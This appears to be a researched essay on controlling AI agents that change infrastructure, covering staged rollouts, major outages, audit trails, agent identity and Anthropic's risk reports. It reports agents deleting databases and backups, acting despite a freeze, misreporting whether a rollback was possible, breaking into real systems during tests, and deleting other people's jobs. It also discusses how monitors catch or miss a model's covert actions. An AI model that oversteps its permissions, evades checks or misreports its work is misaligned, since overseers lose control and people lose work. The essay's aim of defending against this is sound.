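1. The team releases the change to a first group, often called a canary. CrowdStrike, a security company, starts new versions of its software on its own computers and then moves to customers who volunteered for early releases.
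2. Monitoring software compares the group's health signals, such as crashes, error rates and response times, with their usual values or with machines that don't have the change yet.
3. The change stays there for a set waiting time, so that slower faults have a chance to appear.
4. If a signal gets worse than a set limit, the system halts the rollout and restores the previous version. Otherwise it moves on to a larger group and starts again.

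How much the first group reveals depends on its size and the waiting time. If a fault hits a share p of machines each hour at random, the chance of seeing it at least once on n machines in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ.

For a fault that hits 0.1% of machines an hour, the chances are:

| Machines in the first group | 1 hour | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 7.7% | 21.3% |
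| 100 | 9.5% | 55.1% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

Running a change on a hundred machines for ten hours tests it as well as running it on a thousand for one hour, so a small company can make up for having fewer machines by waiting longer.

One crash isn't enough to identify a fault, though, because machines also crash for ordinary reasons. Suppose they do so at a rate of 0.1% an hour. In an hour, 1,000 machines would have about one crash without the fault and two with it, so a system that halts the rollout at five crashes would stop the bad change only about 5% of the time. After a full day, the expected counts are 24 without the fault and 48 with it, and a limit of 36 crashes would stop the bad change about 97% of the time and a good one about 1% of the time. Teams that shorten the wait to keep up with their agents lose much of this ability to tell a bad change from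 a good one.

### Faults that pass every stage

The formula assumes that every machine is equally likely to show the fault. If the fault needs a condition that doesn't occur in the first group, the team won't see it there however long it waits. The first group should therefore contain every important kind of machine and customer, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows in advance which differences matter.

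Some faults appear too late for a staged rollout to catch. A change that installs a certificate valid for 30 days will pass a week-long rollout, then fail everywhere on the same day when the certificate expires. A log that slowly fills a disk can also cause failures after the rollout has finished.

Other faults never affect a health signal. If an agent gives a role too many permissions, nothing crashes, and fewer tasks may fail than before. If it cuts log retention from a year to thirty days, the servers run just as well and cost less. A staged rollout would therefore promote both changes to the whole company. These are also the changes that matter most for human control over agents, so a rollout can't replace review.

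Many infrastructure changes can't be rolled out in stages. A company with one customer database can't replace 1% of it first. It can try the change on a copy in the staging environment, which would reveal an unexpected deletion if the copy contains records and somebody checks them afterward.

### Changes that went everywhere at once

Three large technology companies, all of which used staged rollouts for some of their changes, caused four major outages with changes that skipped them.

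| Outage | What reached everything | Reach | Time until the company withdrew or disabled the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A file of threat-detection rules | 8.5 million Windows devices | 78 minutes |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | A quota policy with blank fields | Google Cloud services worldwide | About 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A file used to recognize bots | Most of its core traffic | About 3 hours |
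| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A switch to turn off a testing tool | 28% of its web traffic | 25 minutes |

CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash of 19 July to a new type of detection rule that was supposed to have 21 inputs, when the software supplied only 20. The tests and the first rules accepted any value for the last input, so the software never read it. That day's new rule required a particular value. The program that validated the rule was also written for 21 inputs, so it passed the rule, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing input.

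New versions of the software went out in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but the rule files had neither protection. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the new rules partly because it trusted the validator and because four earlier releases of the same type had worked. The crash was so immediate that releasing the rules to even a tiny first group would have revealed it.

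Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected under 1% of all Windows machines, though many of them ran critical services. Withdrawing the file protected only computers that hadn't received it yet. GeekWire reported that somebody had to start the others in safe mode and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that this meant visiting each machine unless the administrator could automate the fix. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike promised to release its rules in stages, let customers control when they arrive, and check the number of inputs.

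Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's account of a staged rollout that failed to catch a fault. On 29 May, Google started releasing new code for checking customers' quotas, one region at a time. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and there were no such policies during the rollout. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields was added to Google's database, which copied it around the world within seconds, and the quota-checking program crashed in every region.

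Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had an off switch, which took effect everywhere after about 40 minutes. But in one large region, the restarting programs overloaded the database they depended on, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down the page where Google posts its incident reports.

A feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have limited the damage only if the feature had still been off in most regions when the bad policy arrived, or if somebody had tested it with blank fields. Google's claim that a flag would have caught the problem in testing therefore seems too optimistic. Its promise to spread such data gradually, whatever the business need for speed, is a more convincing remedy. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, guesses that the instant copying was a deliberate business requirement, and suggests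 that companies should challenge such requirements.

In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) ranks data changes as scarier than code or configuration changes. He also points out that Google doesn't explain the reason for the policy change or how often such changes happen. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the company had been lucky for years or had just done something unusual.

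*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The company was gradually introducing a change to database permissions, and the change caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query's results went into a file that Cloudflare regenerated every five minutes and sent to every machine. The file became too large for the software that read it, and the software failed. Cloudflare had staged the permissions change but not the release of the file it affected. The company promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and to add more off switches.

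On 5 December, engineers were again rolling out a change gradually, this time to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off through a system that reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) explains that this triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for many years. The bug affected only customers who used both an older version of the traffic software and a particular set of security rules, so testing first on a group with the newer version would not have revealed it. Cloudflare had planned staged configuration releases after November but hadn't finished that work.

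By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases most configuration changes gradually, watches for errors and rolls back automatically. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. The company says this would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, but the claim covers only faults the company already understood.

None of these outages required an AI to make the change. CrowdStrike's detection engineers write its rules, Cloudflare describes its own staff making the changes, and TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* reproduces an early statement in which Google blamed an "invalid automated quota update". Companies rarely publish a report when a staged rollout stops a bad change, so these cases can't show how often rollouts work. They do show that a company can release code in careful stages while sending out data and settings by a faster route. An AI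 agent that meets an obstacle halfway through a task might take the same shortcut as the engineers who switched off the testing tool, and it would have far more chances to.

### When reversal can replace approval

A person has less reason to read a change beforehand if the team can undo it with little work. In the workload example from earlier, 2% of changes are harmful, and a reviewer who spends 18 minutes reading each change catches about 70% of those. If a harmful change takes an hour of work to notice and reverse, reading a change saves 0.84 minutes on average (0.02 × 0.7 × 60) but takes 18. If a harmful change loses 100,000 minutes of work because it deletes a database with no backup, reading saves about 1,400 minutes on average. With these numbers, reading saves more time than it takes once the average harmful change loses more than about 21 hours of work.

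This suggests letting agents roll out easily reversible changes in stages without approval, and reserving reviewers' time for changes that can be undone only from a backup or not at all. Reviewers who read fewer changes would learn less about the system, so the benefit is somewhat smaller than one would estimate from the numbers. This arrangement is Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, in a case where the agent is easy to overrule.

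A team can rely on reversing a change only if it has tested the reversal. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used a switch that had successfully stopped many other incidents. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. During an outage in November, most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control page because the login depended on the systems that had failed. Cloudflare has since built alternative ways to access 18 important services, and more than 200 people practiced using them in a drill in April 2026.

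### Many changes and no known good state

Reverting a change also gets harder as agents make more changes after it. If an agent adds a network and later changes put servers on it, removing the network would break the servers. If each later change has a 1% chance of depending on the faulty one, the team has a 74% chance of being able to revert the faulty change alone after 30 more changes, but only a 9% chance after 240. So if agents make 240 changes a day, the team usually can't revert a faulty change alone when the fault takes a day to notice.

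The team could instead restore the whole configuration from the day before. This also removes every other change made since then, which may include security fixes, and it can leave an old application running against a database whose tables have changed. Cloudflare's system for running customers' programs had more than 50 deployments in seven days, and often one release was still spreading when the next began. In such a system, yesterday's version may never have been running everywhere at once.

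To find the faulty change, an engineer can test a state halfway through the list for the fault, then keep halving what remains. This takes about eight tests for 240 changes. But it works only if the fault appears reliably, and in Cloudflare's November outage it didn't. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which made the engineers suspect an attack. They decided to concentrate on restoring an earlier file more than two hours after the first errors. Once they had stopped the bad files, installing a good one took six minutes.

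Even a state that worked may have had a hidden fault. CrowdStrike's software had contained the miscount since February, and Google's had contained its fault for two weeks. Restoring the previous day's data would have ended either outage, but it would have left the fault in the software, where another unusual input could trigger it.

If agents have made most of the changes, the operators may have to ask an agent which earlier state was good. The agent's answer can be wrong, as Replit's agent was about whether a rollback was possible. A team depends less on such answers if it regularly runs its own tests, marks a version of the files as good, and keeps a database backup from the same moment. It has to do this more often than agents make changes that build on one another, or the version it restores will always be out of date.

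After their outages, Google froze changes to the affected system, and Cloudflare froze changes to its whole network, until they had better protection. A freeze gives people time to work out what state their systems are in. A freeze on AI agents has to be enforced by limiting their credentials, since Lemkin's agent made changes despite a freeze that existed only as an instruction. The company also needs people who can run the infrastructure by hand while the agents are stopped.

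## Do audit trails show which changes an AI made and who approved them?

To revert a faulty change or withdraw an agent's credentials, a team must know which change caused the damage and which agent made it. Premise 5 is that the record will show this. For changes that go through a pull request, the record is usually reliable about who approved them but much less reliable about whether an AI wrote them.

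### Four records of one change

The full history of a change is split across four records. The commit history holds the edited lines, and the review record at the code hosting site holds the pull request and its approvals. The pipeline log records the plan and apply steps. The cloud provider's activity log, which Amazon calls CloudTrail, lists the requests that reached the live infrastructure. An investigator links each record to the next by finding a value that appears in both.

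The table extends the earlier example of an agent that cuts log retention from a year to thirty days. In this invented case, an engineer called Maria asked the agent to reduce storage costs, and her colleague Daniel approved the result. The third column shows the records if the agent has its own accounts, and the last column shows how they differ if it uses Maria's.

| Record | Link to the next record | Agent has its own accounts | Agent uses Maria's accounts |
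| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Ticket number | Maria asks the agent to cut costs (ticket 412) | The same, if anyone kept it |
| Commit history | Commit hash | `infra-agent` edits the retention setting | Chain breaks: Maria appears as the author |
| Review record | Hash of the merged commit | `infra-agent` opens request 1187, Daniel approves it at 10:41 | Chain breaks: Maria appears to have opened it |
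| Pipeline log | Run number | Run 20931 applies the merged commit | The same |
| Cloud activity log | None | Session `run-20931` sets retention to 30 days at 10:44 | The same |

Shortened, the last entry would look like this:

```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-09-14T10:44:07Z",
  "eventName": "PutRetentionPolicy",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/terraform-apply/run-20931"
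  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "logGroupName": "/payments/api",
    "retentionInDays": 30
  }
}
```

Investigators usually start here, with the effect, and work backwards. The entry shows a role that every run of the pipeline shares, rather than Maria, Daniel or the agent. Only the session name at the end, which the pipeline sets, identifies the run. Unless the team changes the setting, Amazon's plug-in for GitHub gives every run the same session name, so investigators have to match entries to runs by time, which is hard when several runs overlap.

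The logs that link an approved change to what the pipeline did can also expire. By default, GitHub deletes pipeline logs after 90 days, and Amazon's standard event history covers 90 days. After that, the commit and the approval remain, but the team can't see what the pipeline did with them unless it has stored the logs elsewhere.

### When the agent borrows a login

In the last column of the table, the damage is limited. The approval is still recorded, and an investigator can still trace the effect to the pull request, but she won't learn that an agent wrote it.

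The agent leaves less of a record if it skips the pipeline and calls Amazon with Maria's key. There is no commit, pull request or run, and the activity log has one entry, under Maria's name. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that no later log can separate an agent's action from a person's if the agent used that person's credential. AWS lists reusing human logins as a common mistake in running agents. At Amazon, Kiro reportedly had the permissions of the engineer operating it when it deleted the environment, so the activity log may have shown only that engineer.

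Audit trails can fail to show who requested a change even when every agent has its own login. One agent may split a request into parts and hand them to other agents, with no log that preserves the path back to the person who asked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the attribution gap, and considers a call made this way more dangerous than one without a login because it passes every formal check. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Strata sells identity software, so it benefits from a low figure.

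### How researchers find undeclared agents

Barrak and colleagues show how often the authorship record is wrong for infrastructure. After setting aside pull requests from openly declared agents, they checked every commit in the other 339,196 against 14 rules for detecting co-author lines, footers such as "Generated with Claude Code", and agents' e-mail addresses or accounts. They classified a pull request as the work of a silent agent if they found at least one match. They classified the remaining requests as automation if they came from accounts that GitHub marks as bots, and as human otherwise.

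This left 27,842 requests from silent agents and 199,343 with no trace of one, which is where the figure of 12.3% comes from. (The paper gives the share of bots among apparently human requests as both 32.9% and 35.8%. The lower figure seems to include the silent agents' requests in the total and the higher one to leave them out.)

The share of agent requests that are not openly declared is growing. Declared requests stayed between about 700 and 1,300 a month after mid-2025, so roughly 7,000 of the 8,057 agent requests in May 2026 could be identified only from traces in the commits.

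Barrak and colleagues treat their count of silent agents as a minimum, because the rules miss agents that leave no trace. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that a setting in `.claude/settings.json` stops Claude Code from signing commits, and that all the traces agents leave in commits can be switched off similarly. If the team keeps this file in the repository, an agent could itself propose the edit that turns signing off.

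The count is a minimum, but the percentage may be too high. The researchers searched for requests whose title or description mentions a tool such as Terraform. Agents tend to write longer descriptions, so the search may have found a larger share of their requests than of people's. Some of the growth could also come from changes in the tools' default settings.

The number of AI-made changes a search finds can depend heavily on which records it covers. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found 28,154 commits made under Claude Code's own account by October 2025. Including signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157. For OpenAI's Codex, they found only 843 traceable commits, although another dataset contained 814,522 of its pull requests. They attribute this gap to squash merges, which combine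 a request's commits into a single new one and can drop the agent's name. A team that squashes its merges should therefore look for agents in the review record rather than rely on the main branch.

### Can software recognize unsigned agent work?

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' commits can be recognized without their signatures, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They labeled agents' commits by their signatures, removed the signatures, and trained programs to tell agents' commits from humans' in repositories the programs had not seen.

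Given one commit by an agent and one by a person, the best program rated the agent's as more suspicious about 86% of the time. But only 5.9% of the commits were by agents, so even a modest rate of false alarms on people's commits produced more false alarms than correct detections. At best, about 33 of every 100 commits that a program flagged were an agent's.

The programs relied mostly on the size of the change and the commit message. The typical message from Claude Code had 73 words, while the typical human one had 10. Telling an agent to write short messages would remove much of this evidence. The programs also performed poorly on agents that were missing from their training data. Accuracy for Copilot fell sharply within ten months, when fewer of its commits followed a standard template.

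Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that no detector could settle. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines, judging it probably AI-generated, while the contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. The researchers conclude that detection can help reviewers decide which commits to look at first but can't replace a record made at the time of the change.

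### Giving agents their own identities

The most direct remedy is to give each agent its own account at the code hosting site and its own role in the cloud. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the aim as knowing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. It recommends credentials that expire, have a defined scope and can't be transferred between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each copy of an agent should have a distinguishable identity. If twenty copies share one account, reviewers can't tell from the log which one misread its task.

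Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a server through which agents can call its services, and it marks every request that arrives that way. A team can then write a rule that, for example, lets an engineer delete a database but blocks the same request from her agent. If the agent signs in through a person's authorization, AWS also logs an identifier that connects its later calls to that sign-in. But a server that the team runs itself doesn't add the marks automatically, so the team has to configure it to label its sessions. If several people share a role, AWS lets the team require each of them to state an identity when they take it on.

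Developers have a reason to avoid giving agents separate accounts. Maintainers merge pull requests from openly declared agents less often than those from undeclared ones, so a developer who thinks the label is the cause may prefer to submit an agent's work under her own name. A company will get a more complete record by barring agents from using people's credentials than by asking developers to disclose what they used.

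### Signatures and provenance

Git doesn't check the author's name on a commit, so anyone can commit under someone else's name. In 2021, an attacker added two malicious commits to the programming language PHP under the names of well-known developers. A signed commit is harder to forge because it requires a secret key. But the signature shows only that someone or something with access to the key made the commit, so an AI agent on an engineer's laptop may be able to sign as that engineer.

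Provenance is a record of where something came from, signed by the platform that produced it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification that first covered the build step. A build platform that follows it records which source code and process produced a package, so anyone who installs the package can check that it came from the reviewed code. A Terraform pipeline could produce a similar signed record of the commit and saved plan it applied.

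In version 1.2, SLSA (2025) added a track for source code, with four levels:

1. The team keeps its source in a version control system.
2. The hosting platform preserves the history, prevents anyone from rewriting it, and issues a statement about how each version came to exist.
3. The platform continuously enforces the team's own rules, such as required tests.
4. Two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch.

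The third level helps reveal when an agent or administrator briefly switches off a merge gate. SLSA's *Source* requires the platform to track each rule from a starting version. If the rule lapses, the platform has to restart tracking, so the gap stays visible after somebody turns the rule back on.

At SLSA's fourth level, a trusted person has to be a human. The author may be one of the two trusted people, but an AI agent can't be, so a change that an agent submits under its own account needs two human reviewers. An approval from a second account is evidence of a second reviewer only if a different person controls that account. SLSA also allows lasting exceptions for a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot. The robot must work in explicitly defined contexts, and no single party may have influence over its code or identity. A general-purpose agent that takes instructions from any developer would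 be hard to fit into this definition.

None of these levels measures whether the reviewers understood the change. Voss suggests a modest improvement that any team could make: labeling automatic merges as automatic, so that nobody later mistakes them for a person's decision.

### Logs that an agent can't alter

An agent that administers the infrastructure often also controls the ordinary logs of its own actions. It could delete entries or, as in the example, shorten the time the company keeps them. The usual protection is to copy the logs to a separate cloud account where the agent has no permissions.

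A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a log for agents that work across several organizations. Each entry records the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments, and the organization signs it. If someone changes an entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does the fingerprint of every later entry.

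Someone with the signing key could change an entry and recalculate the whole chain, so an outsider should hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. The chain also won't include actions that nobody logged. Because the proposed log stores only a hash of the arguments, an investigator could use it to confirm a command she already suspected, but not to read an unknown one. An infrastructure team would want to keep the full commands too, with passwords removed.

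### What auditors and the law require

Several audit standards and laws already require records of changes. Most of them predate AI agents.

| Rule | Whom it concerns | What it requires | Is a recorded approval enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2, an auditors' report on a company's controls | Service companies whose customers ask for one | The company authorizes, documents, tests and approves changes | For the approval, usually |
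| PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard | Companies that handle card data | A reason, a security assessment, an approval, tests and a way to recover | No, it covers one item of several |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | The firm records, tests, assesses, approves and verifies changes, with approvers independent of those who request or implement them | Only with the other steps and an independent approver |
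| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | People can understand, override and stop the system | No |

For SOC 2, an auditor typically picks a sample of changes and asks for evidence that each went through the company's process. A pull request with a named approver and passing tests is good evidence. The auditor can't see how long the approver spent on the review, and none of the first three rules sets a minimum, so a company whose reviewers approve everything could pass.

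A change can also break the rules even if its approval is fully recorded. PCI DSS requires companies to keep audit logs for at least twelve months. If Maria's agent cut the retention period for logs covered by the standard to less than that, the change would be a violation, and the audit trail would show that Daniel approved it.

Article 14 comes closest to addressing whether oversight works. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and decide not to follow its output. An approval log could support a claim that they do this, especially if it includes some refusals, but approving a change doesn't meet the requirement if the approver can't tell what the change will do.

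The article doesn't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for most high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* noted, before the delay became law, that the proposal changed when the duties start, not what they require.

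Many infrastructure agents will probably not fall under Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of electricity or water supply, but an agent that maintains a company's storage buckets is unlikely to count as a safety component.

### What a record can and can't do

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* says its logging component "blocks nothing". The component lets people trace actions afterwards, which helps them assign blame (though the blame may fall on a reviewer who had little control), repair the damage and learn from it.

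Knowing which model wrote each change makes repairs easier. Suppose a team discovers that one version of its agent has been granting overly broad permissions for a month. At 240 changes a day, that month contains 7,200 changes. The team can list the suspect changes in minutes and check only those if the log records which model wrote each one, but it has to search all 7,200 if the agent used people's accounts.

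To learn from an incident, investigators also need a record of the steps that came before the harmful one. AWS describes an intrusion in which investigators linked separate log entries by the role, the network address and a recurring session value. The first suspicious entry was a refused attempt to create a user called `adm1n`. An agent's log can contain similar warnings, such as a series of refused requests before the agent finds a key that works. The agent's own explanation is less reliable than the log, as the Replit incident showed.

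A record can prevent harm only if someone reads it before the harm is complete. PCI DSS requires companies to review important security logs at least once a day, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the database and its backups within nine seconds, too fast for anyone reading a log to stop it. When an encryption key is scheduled for deletion, the log shows this at once, and the team has at least seven days to cancel the deletion.

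Maria's change falls between these cases. Amazon can take up to about three days to delete log entries that have passed their retention limit. If an alert about the shortened retention reaches the security team the same afternoon, they may be able to restore the setting before the older logs are deleted. If they find out from the monthly bill, the record will still show who approved the change, but the logs will be gone.

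## How do AI developers review changes to the systems their own models run on?

At an AI developer, the agents that help maintain the merge gate, the permissions and the logs may run on the same models that these controls are supposed to keep in check. This makes it especially hard for the developer to ensure that the agent doesn't control the gate (premise 6).

### How people could lose control

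Developers train large models on clusters, which are groups of machines with thousands of specialized chips. Software on the cluster decides which jobs may run, which accounts may start them and what gets logged. If agents help to maintain this software, people could lose control of them in three steps:

1. An agent changes something that limits or records what AI systems can do.
2. Nobody who understands the effect decides whether to allow the change.
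3. People don't notice until an agent has used the change to do something they can't undo, or until so much depends on it that they can't easily reverse it.

Agents can bypass a control without any of them intending to. Suppose training jobs keep failing because a permission check is slow, and an agent fixes this by letting jobs start without the check when it takes too long. The jobs now finish, and everyone is pleased. Months later, the check takes too long on a busy day, and another agent starts a job that the check would have refused. The first agent was only trying to stop the failures, and the second may not know that there was a check.

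Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers accidents as well as deliberate harm. A model might cause a disaster by pursuing dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations, or by making "more innocent mistakes" where the stakes are high. Anthropic would consider such harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider the harm highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

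Anthropic argues that risk is low partly because a model carrying out a long plan would probably get caught at some point, and a few clear detections could lead the company to withdraw or modify the model. Suppose review and monitoring together have a 10% chance (an invented number) of catching each harmful action, independently of the others. A plan that needs 30 such actions then has a 96% chance of being detected at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰), compared with 10% for a plan that needs only one.

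Anthropic rates monitoring and related safeguards, including code review, as moderate protection against a model hiding backdoors in the company's code. It rates them as only weak protection against a model starting a lasting, unmonitored copy of itself on the company's machines, partly because one successful launch could have serious consequences.

The argument from repeated detection is also weaker for accidents. Reviewers who catch a deliberate attempt at sabotage will look for others, but they will probably just correct an honest mistake.

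### Approving code and approving commands

In February, Anthropic required a person to review code before it entered a shared codebase. A Claude model also read each proposed change, looking for common errors, obvious security flaws and differences between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. Its findings did not block merges. Where appropriate, the company also ran invariant tests on new infrastructure code.

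According to Anthropic, its shared codebases contained the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some of the research code. This is a sensible priority, since a change to shared infrastructure affects everyone who uses it. But an experiment can run on the company's machines without its code entering a shared codebase.

Anthropic also limits credentials. A second employee must approve requests for access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other sensitive resources, and users of privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour. The company did not expect to give Claude more access than a single employee has without adding safeguards. An agent using one employee's login should therefore need another person's approval to access sensitive resources, whatever it is trying to do.

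Command approval is the weaker control. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, the same agent that Grigorev used, and it usually asks before running a command that isn't on the user's list of allowed ones. Anthropic admits that this review appears to be weak, and thinks this is likely because users find nothing malicious in the overwhelming majority of reviews and so stop being careful. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands, such as tests, without asking.

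This is the same problem as in visual search, where people overlook things that rarely appear. Anthropic's staff presumably know the agent's faults better than most customers do, so other companies shouldn't expect their own staff to be more careful. The company doesn't say how it judged the reviews or how large the majority of users is, but it has little reason to invent an embarrassing admission.

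Automatically approving an agent's code edits is less risky than automatically approving its commands, because a command takes effect at once, while a person still has to review an edit before it enters a shared codebase. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely tried to force-push to the main branch of a repository, or used login credentials in ways the user hadn't intended. A force push overwrites a branch's history, so it can put code on the main branch without a pull request. If a team sets its hosting site to refuse force pushes, it matters much less whether the user was paying attention when the agent asked for approval.

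Agents also work on the clusters directly. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging flag was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

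Much of that speed probably came from not waiting for a person to study each test. Anthropic doesn't say which commands the engineer approved or how the fix reached the other jobs. The case shows why a developer would want agents on its clusters and why a merge gate covers only part of what the agents do there.

### Eight times as much code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

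Reviewers have to read lines of code whether or not they are useful. If a human still reads every line, the average engineer has to review about as much code as she merges. Google's median developer spent 2.6 hours a week on review. If Anthropic's engineers spent the same in 2024 and still read at the same pace, they would now need about 21 hours a week. Anthropic doesn't publish the real figure, and some AI-written code may be repetitive and quick to read.

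Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code entirely and review Claude's instead once Claude's code is as good as theirs. Many of its staff think Claude's code is already roughly that good. The company warns that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it.

A review bottleneck weakens human control only if the company clears the queue by reading less. The company that He and colleagues studied partly did this, and a developer racing its competitors would have a strong incentive to do the same.

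An example from Anthropic shows how hard it would be for people to keep reading every change. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made a class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic explains that fixing other people's bugs is slow because people struggle to keep track of so much unfamiliar context. Reviewers have the same difficulty. At ten minutes per fix, reading all 800 would take more than three working weeks, and ten minutes might not be enough to understand an unfamiliar part of the system.

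In February, Anthropic still argued that people took part in and reviewed all the critical parts of its research and development. The company considered this only a weak protection against models quietly underperforming on safety research, and expected the protection to weaken further as it built more automated research agents.

The automated reviewer can do some of the reading, but it is also a Claude model and may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the change. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 for this in February and had moved to Opus 4.8 by its next report. An agent that prepares such an upgrade is working on a check that its own later changes must pass.

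### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

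The two ratings don't measure quite the same thing. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new threat model explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. The rating therefore rose even though it covers fewer kinds of harm, and it no longer covers an agent that removes a permission check to stop jobs from failing.

Separating accidents from misalignment is reasonable because they need different remedies. A better-behaved model would not necessarily make fewer mistakes about what a setting does. But if no other rating covers accidents, readers may assume that "low" covers them too. Mowshowitz objects to excluding accidents and cites OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. He thinks most of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training pipeline, was incidental to what the agents were trying to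 do.

Some behavior falls between an accident and a deliberate attack. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. It found what it calls recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. A model with this tendency might remove a safeguard on a cluster only because the safeguard kept it from finishing its task.

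The incidents are weak evidence about infrastructure work, though. Anthropic had told the models to carry out cyberattacks, and it thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found no attempt by the models to avoid oversight or conceal evidence.

The most important change for human review would be that people no longer do most of Anthropic's code reviews, but it is uncertain whether this has happened. Mowshowitz infers it from the August description of pull-request review, which names the Claude model that does it. Anthropic may have described only the automated part and left the human requirement as it was. The company could clarify in one sentence whether people still review most changes or only some.

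Anthropic now reviews the risk of a new model before deploying it internally. For its most capable model, known only as Model 2, it began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. This resembles a staged rollout in which the model itself is the change. Mowshowitz notes that the internal deployment review is much shorter than the later ones and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

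### Failures that no pull request would have shown

The August report also describes an incident in which an agent damaged work on a sensitive cluster. According to Mowshowitz, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents. The new agents ran without asking for permission because old instructions were still in place. No one was monitoring the employee's use of AI or the new agents. The agent then deleted a number of other people's jobs, apparently by accident, which is how the company noticed it and shut it down.

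*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same document, adds that the team couldn't determine what the agent had intended because logs were missing. So three of the premises failed together: the agents' actions didn't pass through a gate, the record was incomplete, and permission checks were off for agents that another agent had started. Human review of shared code would probably not have helped, because starting and deleting jobs doesn't require merging code.

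The company also found out only because the agent deleted jobs that people wanted. If it had started extra jobs instead, someone might have noticed the chip use, but much later.

A second failure lasted far longer. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it normally runs filters that stop models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on the contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges.

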